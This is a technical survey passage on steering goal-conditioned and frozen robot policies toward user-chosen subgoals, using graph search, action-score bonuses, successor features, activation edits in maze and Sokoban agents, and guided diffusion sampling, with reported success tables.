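Value functions sometimes make two places on opposite sides of a wall look close together, and a search for the shortest chain tends to use these false shortcuts. The method therefore penalizes any hop of at least τ steps, giving a hop of x steps a weight of x × 1000^(x/τ) instead of x. With τ = 24, four hops of 12 steps have a total weight of 48, while a single hop of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The search can still use long hops when no other chain exists, because removing them completely often left no path to the goal.

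The tests used simulated mazes and five kinds of policy, all trained by reinforcement learning on stored runs. HIQL and OTA (Ahn et al.) already choose their own subgoals. GCIQL, QRL and SAW (Zhou and Kao) have a single level and normally receive only the final goal. In the largest mazes, no training run was long enough to cover a whole route. The table shows success rates without and with the search.

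| Policy | Moving point | Four-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 0% → 81% | 1% → 79% | 4% → 78% |
| GCIQL | 0% → 98% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| QRL | 55% → 93% | 2% → 52% | 1% → 4% |
| SAW | 7% → 82% | 0% → 37% | 0% → 80% |
| OTA | 43% → 87% | 35% → 71% | 82% → 89% |

The weights were the same in each comparison, so the subgoals account for the difference. With the moving point, GCIQL went from never reaching the goal to almost always reaching it, which means it could already travel each short stretch of the route. It gained nothing with the humanoid because it was unreliable even over short distances.

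A search, not a person, chose these subgoals, and its only purpose was to reach the final goal. But a person might do as well with fairly simple knowledge of the layout. When Opryshko and colleagues replaced the learned distances with straight-line distances between body positions, HIQL still reached 83% with the point, 60% with the four-legged robot and 73% with the humanoid, though the search still picked states from recorded runs and penalized long hops.

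The method raised success by at most 2 percentage points on four tasks in which a robot arm handled objects. Judged by the value function, the training data for these tasks had almost no states between the start and the goal, so the search found no useful subgoals. Opryshko and colleagues say that in such cases the policy does what it would have done without the method. But their full results include some losses, such as a drop from 62% to 40% in QRL's success with the four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze.

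*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports a similar effect in planners, which use a frozen model to predict the results of possible actions and then choose among them. Replacing the final goal with a nearer waypoint from past experience raised success, and the gains grew with the distance to the goal. The paper also proves that a planner aiming at the final goal can get stuck even if its predictions and short-range search are perfect. For example, a planner that scores positions by their straight-line distance to the goal may stop at a wall, because every short move around it first takes the planner farther from the goal.

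Bagatella and colleagues, whose method updates the weights during use, point out that subgoal search can do no better than the best the trained policy can do with any goal.

### How far ahead to place a subgoal

Subgoals can be too close in practice, although in the model of the robot on a line the nearest correct subgoal is always the best. When Opryshko and colleagues always gave the policy the next state on the chain, success fell, especially with the moving point in the largest mazes. They suggest that such close subgoals control the policy's movements in too much detail. Park and colleagues trained HIQL with different subgoal distances and found that it generally did best at 25 to 50 steps and clearly worse at 5 or fewer.

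The best distance also depends on the robot. These are HIQL's success rates when Opryshko and colleagues varied T, the farthest a subgoal could be, and kept τ at 24:

| Farthest subgoal | Moving point | Four-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 57% | 41% | 66% |
| 48 steps | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| 96 steps | 63% | 2% | 80% |

A user can find a suitable distance by giving the robot a few goals at increasing distances and noting where it starts to fail. If W is farther than that, the user can add subgoals on the way.

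### Subgoals on and off the route

A subgoal on the best route to G should leave the robot's next action almost unchanged, and a subgoal elsewhere should often change it. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A network converts the robot's position and the target's position into points in an abstract space. The policy receives the direction and distance from one point to the other, along with the robot's full state. It learned by trial and error, using places the robot had already visited as goals, with more goals supplied by relabeling.

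The researchers took three trained policies that moved a point through a maze. For each policy, they drew 20,000 pairs of a start and a final goal, and compared the action it chose for the final goal with the actions it chose for two substitute goals. One substitute was the midpoint of a shortest path from the start to the final goal. The other was a place off that path, as far from the start as the midpoint was. They measured the similarity of two actions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

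| Substitute target | Average similarity to the final-goal action | Action points broadly along a shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint on the path | 0.789 | 95.2% |
| Place off the path | −0.072 | 41.9% |

A midpoint on the route thus kept the action roughly the same, while a place off the route usually changed it a lot. At the fork, a point halfway along the left-hand route would keep the robot going left, and W would send it right. The test compared single actions and did not measure whether the policies went on to reach the substitute goals.

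In another maze, with a robot that could only drive forward and turn, the researchers reversed the direction they gave the policy and changed nothing else. Success fell from 45.8% to 0.2%, which confirms that the policy relies on its goal input. Without that reliance, a user could not change the policy's behavior by changing its goal.

Choosing a subgoal on the route was harder than following one. In a separate test, 32 randomly drawn candidates included at least one place farther along a shortest path in 77.7% of cases. The method's scoring rule picked such a place only 12.9% to 18.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a random choice. A person who can see the maze would often recognize a good candidate at once.

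### When to return to the final goal

Switching rules designed for automatic subgoals can override a user's request. Test-Time Graph Search directs the robot to the final goal as soon as that goal appears to be within T steps. At the fork, G is only 6 steps away, so with T = 24 the robot would drop W immediately and go left. HIQL picks a new subgoal at every step. Both rules make sense when subgoals serve only to help the robot reach G, but a user who asks for the door wants the robot to go through it. The system should keep W as the goal until the robot reaches it, however close G is.

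It also needs a rule for deciding that the robot has arrived. Most systems count a goal as reached when the robot is within a threshold distance of it, and that threshold can be too large. If the threshold is 3 steps from W, the goal switches back after the robot takes one step from the fork, and the robot turns round. With a threshold of 2 steps, the two directions are equally good at the moment of the switch. With a threshold of 1 step, the robot carries on through the door. If the system uses a large threshold, the user can place the subgoal a little beyond the door.

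If the person switches goals too late, the robot may wait at the door until they do. Training gives a goal-conditioned policy little incentive to leave a goal it has reached, and some training methods teach it to stay. Swaminathan and colleagues kept each waypoint active for 25 steps during training, so their policies often reached one early and practiced staying there. On two tasks in which a robot arm pushed a cylinder to a target, these policies kept the cylinder in the target area for 66% and 61% of the time after first getting it there, compared with 39% and 36% for versions trained without waypoints.

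The robot may also never reach the subgoal. Opryshko and colleagues found that most failures in their mazes happened when the policy got stuck near a subgoal or overshot it, not because the planned route was impossible. Lee's rule of moving on once the agent has passed a subgoal handles overshooting, but it also means that the agent can move on after a near miss. A time limit handles the case where the robot is stuck. When Opryshko and colleagues measured how reliably policies reached goals at different distances, they allowed 1.5 times the number of steps in an expert's run. By the same rule, the robot at the fork would have 6 steps to reach the door, after which the system could return to G or ask the user for another subgoal.

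## Giving a subgoal to a policy that takes no goal as input

Software can still direct a policy that has no goal input toward a subgoal by raising the scores of actions that lead toward it, computing new values for a reward that includes reaching it, or editing the network's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Unlike the weights, they change with the input.

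### Adding a bonus to the action scores

If the policy compares actions by their Q-values, a program can make it choose the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

H(s, a) is 1 if the action serves the subgoal and 0 otherwise, and β is the size of the bonus. This is action biasing, except that Knox and Stone used a prediction of human approval instead of H. H could be computed from a map, and would be 1 for any action that shortens the path to W.

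| Steps along the right route | Q-value of turning back | Q-value of carrying on | Bonus needed to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fork) | −6 (going left) | −8 | More than 2 |
| 1 | −7 | −9 | More than 2 |
| 2 | −8 | −8 | Any (a tie) |
| 3 | −9 | −7 | None |

The robot goes through the door if the program keeps a bonus of 3 in place. If the program gives the bonus only once, at the fork, the robot turns back after one step, as it does after a one-step push.

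On the way to the door the robot gives up an advantage of 2, then 2, then 0. The total is 4, which is the number of steps the detour adds. The two numbers agree for any route if outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, because the advantage of a step is then

A = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

The sum over a whole route adds and subtracts each intermediate value once, so these values cancel. This leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting point, which is −10 − (−6) = −4.

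β is therefore the most that the robot will give up in a single step. With β = 3 it accepts a step that costs 2 but refuses one that costs 50, such as a step into a stairwell. This limit does not cover the whole trip. Each step directly away from G costs 2, so a subgoal 100 steps in the wrong direction costs 200 in total, and the robot accepts every one of those steps. A program could keep a running total of the advantage given up and check with the user before it passes a set amount.

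The right size for β depends on how far apart the Q-values are. In one of their experiments, Knox and Stone let β rise as high as 100 for driving a car up a hill and 200 for balancing a pole, the upper end of what had worked in earlier tests. The estimated Q-values may also be wrong. A policy that always goes left rarely took the right-hand route late in training, so its network may estimate the gap as 5 when it is really 2, and a bonus of 3 then doesn't change which way it goes.

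### Overriding some of the policy's choices

Control sharing, the other method that did well in Knox and Stone's tests, avoids the problem of scale. With probability β (or always, if β is 1 or more), the agent takes the action with the highest H. Otherwise it follows the policy. Suppose β is 0.8 at the fork and the robot breaks ties at random. It takes the first two steps to the right with probability 0.8 each and the third with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so it walks straight to the door in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 58% of runs.

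Knox and Stone point out that such sudden switches between two policies can make an agent's behavior erratic. Users may also dislike them. Krening and Feigh (2019) report in *Newtonian Action Advice* that people grow more frustrated when an agent follows their advice only some of the time, because the agent seems to ignore them.

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, can work with a policy that gives action probabilities but no Q-values. It uses a person's "good" and "bad" labels to estimate how likely each action is to be correct, then multiplies these probabilities by the policy's own. Suppose a robot's policy goes right 0.2% of the time and left otherwise, and the person's feedback favors right by 9 to 1. The products are 0.002 × 0.9 for right and 0.998 × 0.1 for left, so after normalization the robot goes right 1.8% of the time. The same feedback would make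 an undecided policy go right 90% of the time, but it has little effect on a policy that has almost stopped going right.

All these tests involved agents that were still learning. Knox and Stone usually reduced β after each episode so that the agent's own learning took over. In the experiment with the high values of β, a person could step in at any time. β rose in situations where the person had recently given feedback and fell afterward. Both action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than learning alone, but with three runs per condition the differences were not statistically significant. The formulas apply unchanged to a frozen policy, but a frozen policy never learns from the guidance, so the program has to supply it again on every trip.

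### Advice that lasts for several steps

Krening and Feigh built an agent that follows each command for a fixed number of steps and then returns to its own choices, so a user at the fork would not have to repeat "right" at every step. The agent also remembers the advice for every state it passes through, and new advice replaces old. They suggest starting with advice that lasts 2 to 8 seconds, which the designer multiplies by the number of steps per second to get the number of steps.

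They tested the method in a small game in which the agent has to find an injured person and carry them to an exit near a radiation leak. When each piece of advice lasted 5 steps, a simulated user got the agent through in 10 steps with only "down" and "right", for a reward of 102. That path ran next to the radiation, and four pieces of advice took the agent around it in 12 steps, for a reward of 100. The agent did this from the first episode, before it could have learned much, so the result came from the advice lasting several steps.

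Persistence can also cause trouble. In another simulation, where the program gave advice at a random 20% of steps, the agent sometimes kept walking into a wall because old advice still applied there. A person watching would have corrected the agent.

Krening and Feigh then had 24 people train this agent and a policy-shaping agent. The participants found the agent with lasting advice less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. It also earned more reward from about the same number of instructions. But the participants gave this agent directions and gave the policy-shaping agent praise or criticism, so the study does not separate the effect of advice that lasts from the effect of being able to say what to do next.

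### Recomputing values for a new reward

A Q-value adds up everything that counts toward the reward, so it cannot show how much of the total came from steps and how much from anything else. Successor features keep the parts separate. For each action, a network predicts how much of each feature the robot will collect from then on, such as the number of steps it will take and the number of times it will enter W. These predictions form a list, ψ(s, a). The user's wishes form another list, w, with one weight per feature, and the Q-value for those wishes is

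Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where the dot means multiplying each prediction by its weight and adding the results. The method builds on work by Dayan in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues gave it this form in 2017. A change of reward then requires new weights but no new training.

Suppose the robot has stored predictions for two policies, one for each route. Steps have a weight of −1, and the user chooses the weight on W.

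| Stored route | Steps | Entries into W | Q-value if W has weight 3 | Q-value if W has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Right | 10 | 1 | −7 | −5 |

The robot chooses the right-hand route if the weight on W exceeds 4, the reward it loses by taking the detour. One step later, carrying on is worth −9 plus the weight and turning back is worth −7, so a weight above 2 is enough. After two steps, any positive weight is enough. A user who sets the weight to 5 at the fork can therefore leave it unchanged until the robot reaches the door. The bonus in action biasing has to exceed only 2, but the program has to add it again at each step because the Q-values never include the door.

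Generalized policy improvement is the rule for combining stored policies. For each action, the program computes the Q-value under every stored policy and keeps the highest. It then takes the action whose kept value is highest. If the predictions are exact, the robot does at least as well under the new reward as it would with any single stored policy. It can also switch policies partway, for example by following the right-hand policy to the door and then another.

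The weight has to go back to zero when the robot reaches the door. Otherwise, the robot would go in and out of the door forever, because going straight on to G is worth −6, while stepping back, entering W again and then going to G takes 8 steps and earns another 5, for a total of −3. A feature that counts only the first entry would also prevent this, but the state would then have to record whether the robot has already been through the door.

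This method needs more preparation than a bonus. Someone has to choose the features before the user makes a request, and W must be one of them or a combination of them. At least one stored policy also has to go through W. If both stored policies went left, the predicted number of entries into W would be 0 for every action, and no weight could change the choice of action.

### Predictions that cover any subgoal

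Forward-backward representations don't require anyone to choose features by hand. One network learns a vector for every state. Another learns to output a vector that predicts which states the robot will visit after an action. A program turns the user's reward into a task vector by averaging the state vectors, each weighted by the reward in that state. The Q-value is again a dot product. To send the robot to W, the program can use W's vector as the task vector.

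In 2025, researchers used this approach for general-purpose humanoid controllers, such as Meta Motivo in simulation and BFM-Zero on a real robot. These systems also train a policy that takes the task vector as input, so they belong with the goal-conditioned policies. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the predictions to guide frozen policies that don't take a task vector as input.

The method first learns from recorded runs, without rewards, to predict the features of the states that follow a sequence of actions. It assumes that after those actions the robot continues to act as it did in the recordings. For a new task, a program computes the reward for up to 10,000 stored states and derives a task vector from them, without updating any network. The frozen policy then proposes several short action sequences, and the program carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

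The main tests used a policy trained by imitation. In the control tasks, simulated bodies had to walk, run or move to a point. The goal tasks involved mazes and objects.

| Method | Average return on control tasks | Average success on goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward, with its own trained policy | 648 | 39.0% |
| TD-JEPA, a 2026 method with its own trained policy | 661 | 38.0% |
| Frozen imitation policy alone | 58 | 3.0% |
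| Frozen imitation policy, best of 16 proposals | 573 | 38.6% |

On the goal tasks, the scores raised a very weak policy to about the level of policies trained for the purpose. On the control tasks, they raised it most of the way to that level. The scores also helped a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues trained their own copy of TD-JEPA's policy and used their scores to choose among 16 of its proposals, which raised its success on the goal tasks from 30.3% to 39.7%. Choosing randomly among the same proposals gave 31.7%, so the scores account for most of the gain. On the control tasks, the gain was only about 1%.

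These were complete tasks rather than subgoals, but a program could score "reach W" in the same way. A single place is a harder target than a general style of movement. Yao and colleagues found that simple dot products can blur a reward that applies only in a small area, and they trained an extra part of the network to handle such goals. Their method is also limited to choosing among or adjusting what the policy proposes, and on a task with two cubes, success stayed at 0%.

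The assumption about what happens next can also cause errors at the fork. If the recordings are the ten drives to G from the earlier cloning example, the prediction for going right is 10 steps and one entry into W, because nobody turned back. But the frozen policy would turn back after one step, so the program has to score the actions again at each step. After that first step, the score for turning back is a guess, because the recordings contain no example of it. Yao and colleagues prove that the method ranks two actions correctly if their scores differ by more than the combined errors from the network and the assumption. That condition may fail when two routes have nearly equal scores.

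### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

Some networks represent their goal internally, and changing that representation can change where they go. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration, using a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The network took a picture of the maze as input and had no separate goal input. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner instead. In mazes where it could go to only one of the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

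About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 in which the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the most likely action at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

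They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, at a position they chose. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Places far from the usual path to the top right corner were harder to reach.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect by removing the cheese and taking the geometric mean of the probability of the correct action along the direct path to each square. On small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, so at 0.695 the chance of completing a 10-step path with no wrong move is 0.695¹⁰, or 2.6%, though the network may still arrive after a few mistakes. Because the cheese was absent, these results also don't measure how a subgoal competes with the final goal.

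Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. If a policy recognizes its goal in an image, changing the image may give it a subgoal more simply and effectively. At the fork, a program could paint the marker for G onto the door in the image and remove it when the robot arrives.

### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

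*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more complete test, on an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board.

The researchers looked for a plan in this memory. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a square's 32 numbers whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes did much better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the memory contains information about future moves. Each probe has a vector for each answer, such as "from the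 left" or "never", and adding that vector to the memory of a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly.

Bush and colleagues then built levels much like the fork, with a short route that the agent normally takes and a longer one. Their edit had two parts:

1. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route.
2. They added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move.

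The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent had to take the longer route and 200 in which it had to push a box the longer way. The success rate counts only trials in which the agent both followed the longer route and solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent takes the longer route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the longer way | Same, random vectors |
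|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that a user's preferred route can replace the one a policy learned through reinforcement learning, even when the user's route is longer. The results for random vectors varied widely and averaged around 30% in most cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the memory of the short route. The levels were also built by hand with exactly two routes, and the edit blocked one of them throughout.

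*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason why blocking works. In another agent of the same design, the plan is visible without probes, because certain channels are active on squares where the agent or a box will move in a particular direction. The network builds a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Adding "never" to the short route may have an effect similar to a wall.

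Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels in 10,000 situations to change the action the agent was about to take.

| Edited channels | Agent takes the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next action | 99.7% |
| Future box movements | 86.3% |
| Future agent movements | 53.2% |

The channels for the next action give the most reliable control, but they encode only one move. Editing them once at the fork would only move the robot one step to the right. The channels for future movements are closer to a subgoal because they describe the route. The figure for agent movements is low partly because the test included situations where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have no influence then.

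### Finding an edit when there is no visible plan

Many policies are simpler networks that react to the current observation and have no plan to edit. A common technique from language models is to collect activations from good and bad examples and add the difference between their averages to the network's activations. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows why this fails at a fork, where the robot can take either of two routes. Two runs that take different routes have the same observation at the fork, so their activations are identical and the difference is zero. The activations differ only once the robot is on one of the routes, and by then they reflect the result of the choice.

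Their alternative uses gradients, which show how a small change in each activation would change the probability of an action. It works in four steps:

1. Collect some runs and score them, for example with +1 for the route the user wants and −1 for the other.
2. For each action in these runs, calculate the gradient of its log probability with respect to the activations.
3. Multiply each gradient by the score of what followed, after subtracting an average score, and average the results into one vector.
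4. Add this vector to the activations whenever the policy runs, and remove it to restore the original behavior.

The gradients differ at the fork even though the activations are the same. Suppose the last layer computes a score for each action as the dot product of the activations with a vector, u_right or u_left, and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for going right is then

P(left) × (u_right − u_left)

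and the gradient for going left is P(right) × (u_left − u_right), which points the opposite way.

Poupart and colleagues tested this on small grids with an upper and a lower route to the goal. The unsteered policy took the upper route 43% of the time. With vectors made from a single run along each route, the policy took the requested route 82% of the time when it was the upper one and 83% when it was the lower one. The average path grew only from 4.4 to 4.5 steps. Three methods based on differences between activations barely changed which route the policy took. Fine-tuning the weights on the same runs gave 78% and 86%, so a removable vector worked about as well as retraining.

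The policy in this test already used both routes often. An increase from 43% to 82% multiplies the odds by about 6. If a policy takes a route 0.2% of the time, the same increase in odds would raise that to only about 1.2%. A larger vector would have a greater effect, but it would also change the policy's other decisions, because the method adds the same vector in every state.

An edit that is always active can do more harm than good. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) edited a single internal feature of frozen robot models to make them succeed more often. On eight simulated tasks, the unsteered model, which had learned by imitation, succeeded in 23.6% of trials. With edits allowed at any time, it succeeded in 22.4%. Success rose to 36.1% when edits were made only if the feature's recent history resembled that of failed runs and was long enough to judge. The equivalent for a subgoal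 would be to add the vector near the fork and remove it once the robot is past the point of turning back.

The researchers who made the edits in the maze and in Sokoban had full access to the networks. They inspected the channels or trained probes on thousands of runs, and tuned the size of the edits by hand. A user could not do this during a task, but someone can do it beforehand and build an interface for the user. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, prepared a set of internal offsets for robot policies. A person then clicks on an object in the camera image or presses a direction key, and software chooses which offsets to add and how strongly.

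## Steering policies that generate actions by sampling

A generative policy starts each motion from random numbers, so it may go left at a fork on one attempt and right on the next. A program can use this randomness to steer the policy without changing its weights. It can draw several motions and pick the best, push a motion toward the subgoal while the policy is generating it, or start the policy from a rough draft of the motion the user wants.

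### From noise to a motion

Flow policies and diffusion policies are the two common types. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, give the standard training procedure for a flow policy:

1. Take a recorded run of consecutive actions, a₁, and a set of random numbers of the same size, a₀.
2. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: aₜ = t·a₁ + (1 − t)·a₀.
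3. Train the network to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, given the mixture, the time and the robot's observation. This direction is the velocity, v.

To produce a motion, the program starts with fresh noise at t = 0 and repeatedly moves it a little way along the predicted velocity:

aₜ₊ₕ = aₜ + h·v(aₜ, t, observation)

With h = 0.1, the noise becomes a motion in ten steps. A diffusion policy works similarly, but its network predicts the noise in the mixture. At each step, the program removes part of that noise and often adds a little fresh noise.

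Suppose a single number describes the motion at the fork, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the policy learned from ten drives of which one went right. An ideal network would turn two different starting values into these motions:

| Time t | Starting at 1.0 | Starting at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.47 | 0.86 |
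| 1 | −1.00 (left) | 1.00 (right) |

The policy goes right whenever the starting value is above about 1.28. Random noise exceeds that value 10% of the time, which matches how often the demonstrations go right. If reinforcement learning had cut the chance of going right to 0.2%, as in the earlier reweighting example, the starting value would have to exceed 2.88.

### Picking the best of several samples

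The simplest intervention, which Yao and colleagues used in their tests, is to sample N motions, score them and carry out the best one. The score can be the distance to a point the user clicked or the output of a learned value function. The method in *Steering Your Generalists* uses a value function, trained by reinforcement learning on stored runs, to rank the proposals of a general-purpose robot policy.

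When a user picks one of the policy's sampled motions, the robot carries out a motion that the policy produced on its own, so the choice rarely makes the motion less valid. But the samples have to include the motion the user wants. If the policy produces that motion with probability p, the chance that it appears among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Probability of the wanted motion | Chance that 32 samples contain it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
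|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 29 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 6% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

Picking would therefore work well at the fork for the policy cloned from ten drives, but poorly for the policy that almost never goes right after reinforcement learning. The range of actions a policy generates can also narrow during a run. A robot that could reach for any of several objects at the start may produce only motions toward one of them once it is close to that object.

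### Pushing the motion at each denoising step

A program can make rare motions more likely by changing the sample while the policy is generating it. It first needs a score, ξ, that is lower for motions closer to what the user asked for. When a user clicks a point in the image, Wang and colleagues use a depth camera to find its position in space, and ξ is the average distance between that position and the planned positions of the gripper. When the user draws a path, ξ is the sum of the distances between matching points on the path and the plan.

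The gradient ∇ξ shows how ξ would change if each part of the plan moved slightly. The program subtracts a multiple of it from the velocity of a flow policy:

new velocity = v − λ∇ξ

Guidance steers a diffusion policy by adding a multiple of a score's gradient to the predicted noise. According to *VG-Steer* (2026), recent methods share this step and differ mainly in where the score comes from, such as human input, a learned world model, a value function or explicit spatial rules. *VG-Steer* bases its score on how the distances between objects compare with those in a similar demonstration.

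In the example with one number, the sample that starts at 1.0 normally ends at −1, which means left. If the program adds 1 to the velocity at every step, the sample ends at 1.1. The robot now goes right, but slightly past anything in the training data, because the program adds the last push after the network's final correction. If the program stops pushing from t = 0.6, the sample ends at exactly 1.0, because the early pushes are enough to send it right and the network can correct its final position in the remaining steps.

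### Why multiplying works better than adding

Wang and colleagues point out that when the two gradients are added, the samples come from roughly a weighted sum of two distributions, the policy's own and one that favors motions close to the user's input. The sum includes motions that fit the input well but that the policy would never make, whereas the product of the distributions includes only motions that have some probability under both.

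Suppose a user at the fork clicks slightly to one side of the door and hits the wall:

| Motion | Policy | Fit with the click | Average of the two | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 56% |
| Right, through the door | 10% | 35% | 22.5% | 44% |
| Into the wall | 0% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Averaging sends the robot into the wall 30% of the time, while the product never does. The program can also give the click more influence by squaring its column before multiplying, which raises the chance of going through the door to 84% and keeps the chance of hitting the wall at zero. Giving the click twice the policy's weight in an average would raise the chance of hitting the wall to 40%.

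Wang and colleagues call their method for approximating the product stochastic sampling. It changes only four lines of the usual guided program:

1. Start with noise.
2. Estimate the finished motion, using the policy's prediction and the push from the user's input.
3. Add noise to return the motion to the same noise level, and repeat step 2. They used four rounds per level in their maze test.
4. Move to the next lower noise level and continue until no noise is left.

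The repeated rounds let the policy correct distortions from the push before the noise level falls, but they also make the method slower.

### Six strategies in a maze

Wang and colleagues compared six strategies in a simulated maze. Their diffusion policy had learned by imitating 4 million steps of collision-free travel between random places. They chose 100 starting places, each with a sketched path that might pass through walls, and generated 32 plans per sketch. The table shows how far the plans were from the sketches and what share of the plans hit a wall.

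| Strategy | What the program does | Distance, closest plan | Distance, average plan | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ignores the sketch | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | Picks the plan closest to the sketch | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | Replaces the start of the plan with the user's path, then generates the rest | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Biased initialization | Starts denoising from a noisy copy of the sketch | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
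| Guided diffusion | Adds the gradient at each step | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | Adds the gradient over repeated rounds | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Stochastic sampling followed the sketches most closely without causing more collisions. Biased initialization and guided diffusion followed them almost as closely but hit walls six times as often, as expected if they give weight to invalid plans.

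Another policy produced nearly the same plan every time. Ranking its samples left the distance unchanged at 0.26, and replacing the start of its plans raised collisions from 16% to 35%.

### Blocks and a toy kitchen

In the second test, a simulated arm had to build a tower of four blocks in an order the user chose. Its diffusion policy had learned by imitating a motion planner that picked blocks at random. Users wore virtual reality headsets and sketched in three dimensions the motion they wanted.

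| Method | Following rate | Overall success | Followed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guided diffusion at all 100 steps | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Guided diffusion, switched off for the later half | 83% | 84% | 67% |

Switching off the push halfway lowered the following rate by only 3 percentage points and raised followed success from 15% to 67%. The arm's path copied the curves of the user's sketch when the push stayed on throughout, but with only the early push, the arm went to the same block in a straight line, as the planner had done.

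The third test was the toy kitchen described earlier, with a real robot. Guided diffusion completes the comparison:

| Method | Following rate | Overall success | Followed success | Success among runs that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% | 89% |
| Guided diffusion, from a click | 37% | 82% | 32% | 86% |
| Stochastic sampling, from a click | 71% | 73% | 55% | 77% |
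| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

Guided diffusion had no benefit here because the researchers had to keep the guidance weak to avoid incoherent motions. Stochastic sampling could use a setting 20 times as high, but its runs that followed the click failed more often than runs that happened to match the click without steering. Steering with stochastic sampling is therefore worth the extra failures when it matters whether the bowl goes in the microwave or the sink, but not when someone only needs it put away.

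### Using pictures of the outcome

A clicked point specifies where the gripper should go, but not what should happen there. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) instead lets the user provide pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A separate dynamics model predicts what the scene will look like after a proposed motion. The program compares this prediction with each picture, using features from an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels. It then adjusts the motion to bring the predicted result closer to the wanted outcomes and further from the unwanted ones. Du and Song trained the dynamics model on actions with added noise so that it could also predict the results of motions the policy had only partly generated. They also used repeated rounds, as in stochastic sampling.

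DynaGuide's first experiments steered an imitation-trained diffusion policy in CALVIN, a simulated desk with drawers, switches and colored cubes. With drawers, switches and other fixed parts, DynaGuide produced the wanted behavior 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. A goal-conditioned policy was almost perfect when given the type of picture it was trained on, but fell below 10% when the pictures showed the right object in the right state and the robot and everything else in random positions. With these pictures, which are much easier for a user to take, DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well as the goal-conditioned policy.

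To test steering toward a rare behavior, Du and Song removed 99% of the recordings of turning on a switch and retrained the policy. DynaGuide still got it to turn on the switch in 40% of trials, more often than using the same dynamics model to pick among samples. The calculation for 32 samples predicts that picking will work poorly when the wanted behavior is rare.

On a real robot, Du and Song steered a publicly available policy that puts a cup on a saucer. The robot chose the cup of the requested color in 72.5% of trials, and found a red cup hidden behind a gray one in 80%. They also tried to make the robot touch a computer mouse, which the policy had never learned to do. Contacts with the mouse doubled, though the robot still went for the cup more often.

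Du and Song acknowledge that a picture of an outcome does not specify how to reach it. At the fork, a picture of G would not show which route to take, so the user would need a picture of the view from the doorway.

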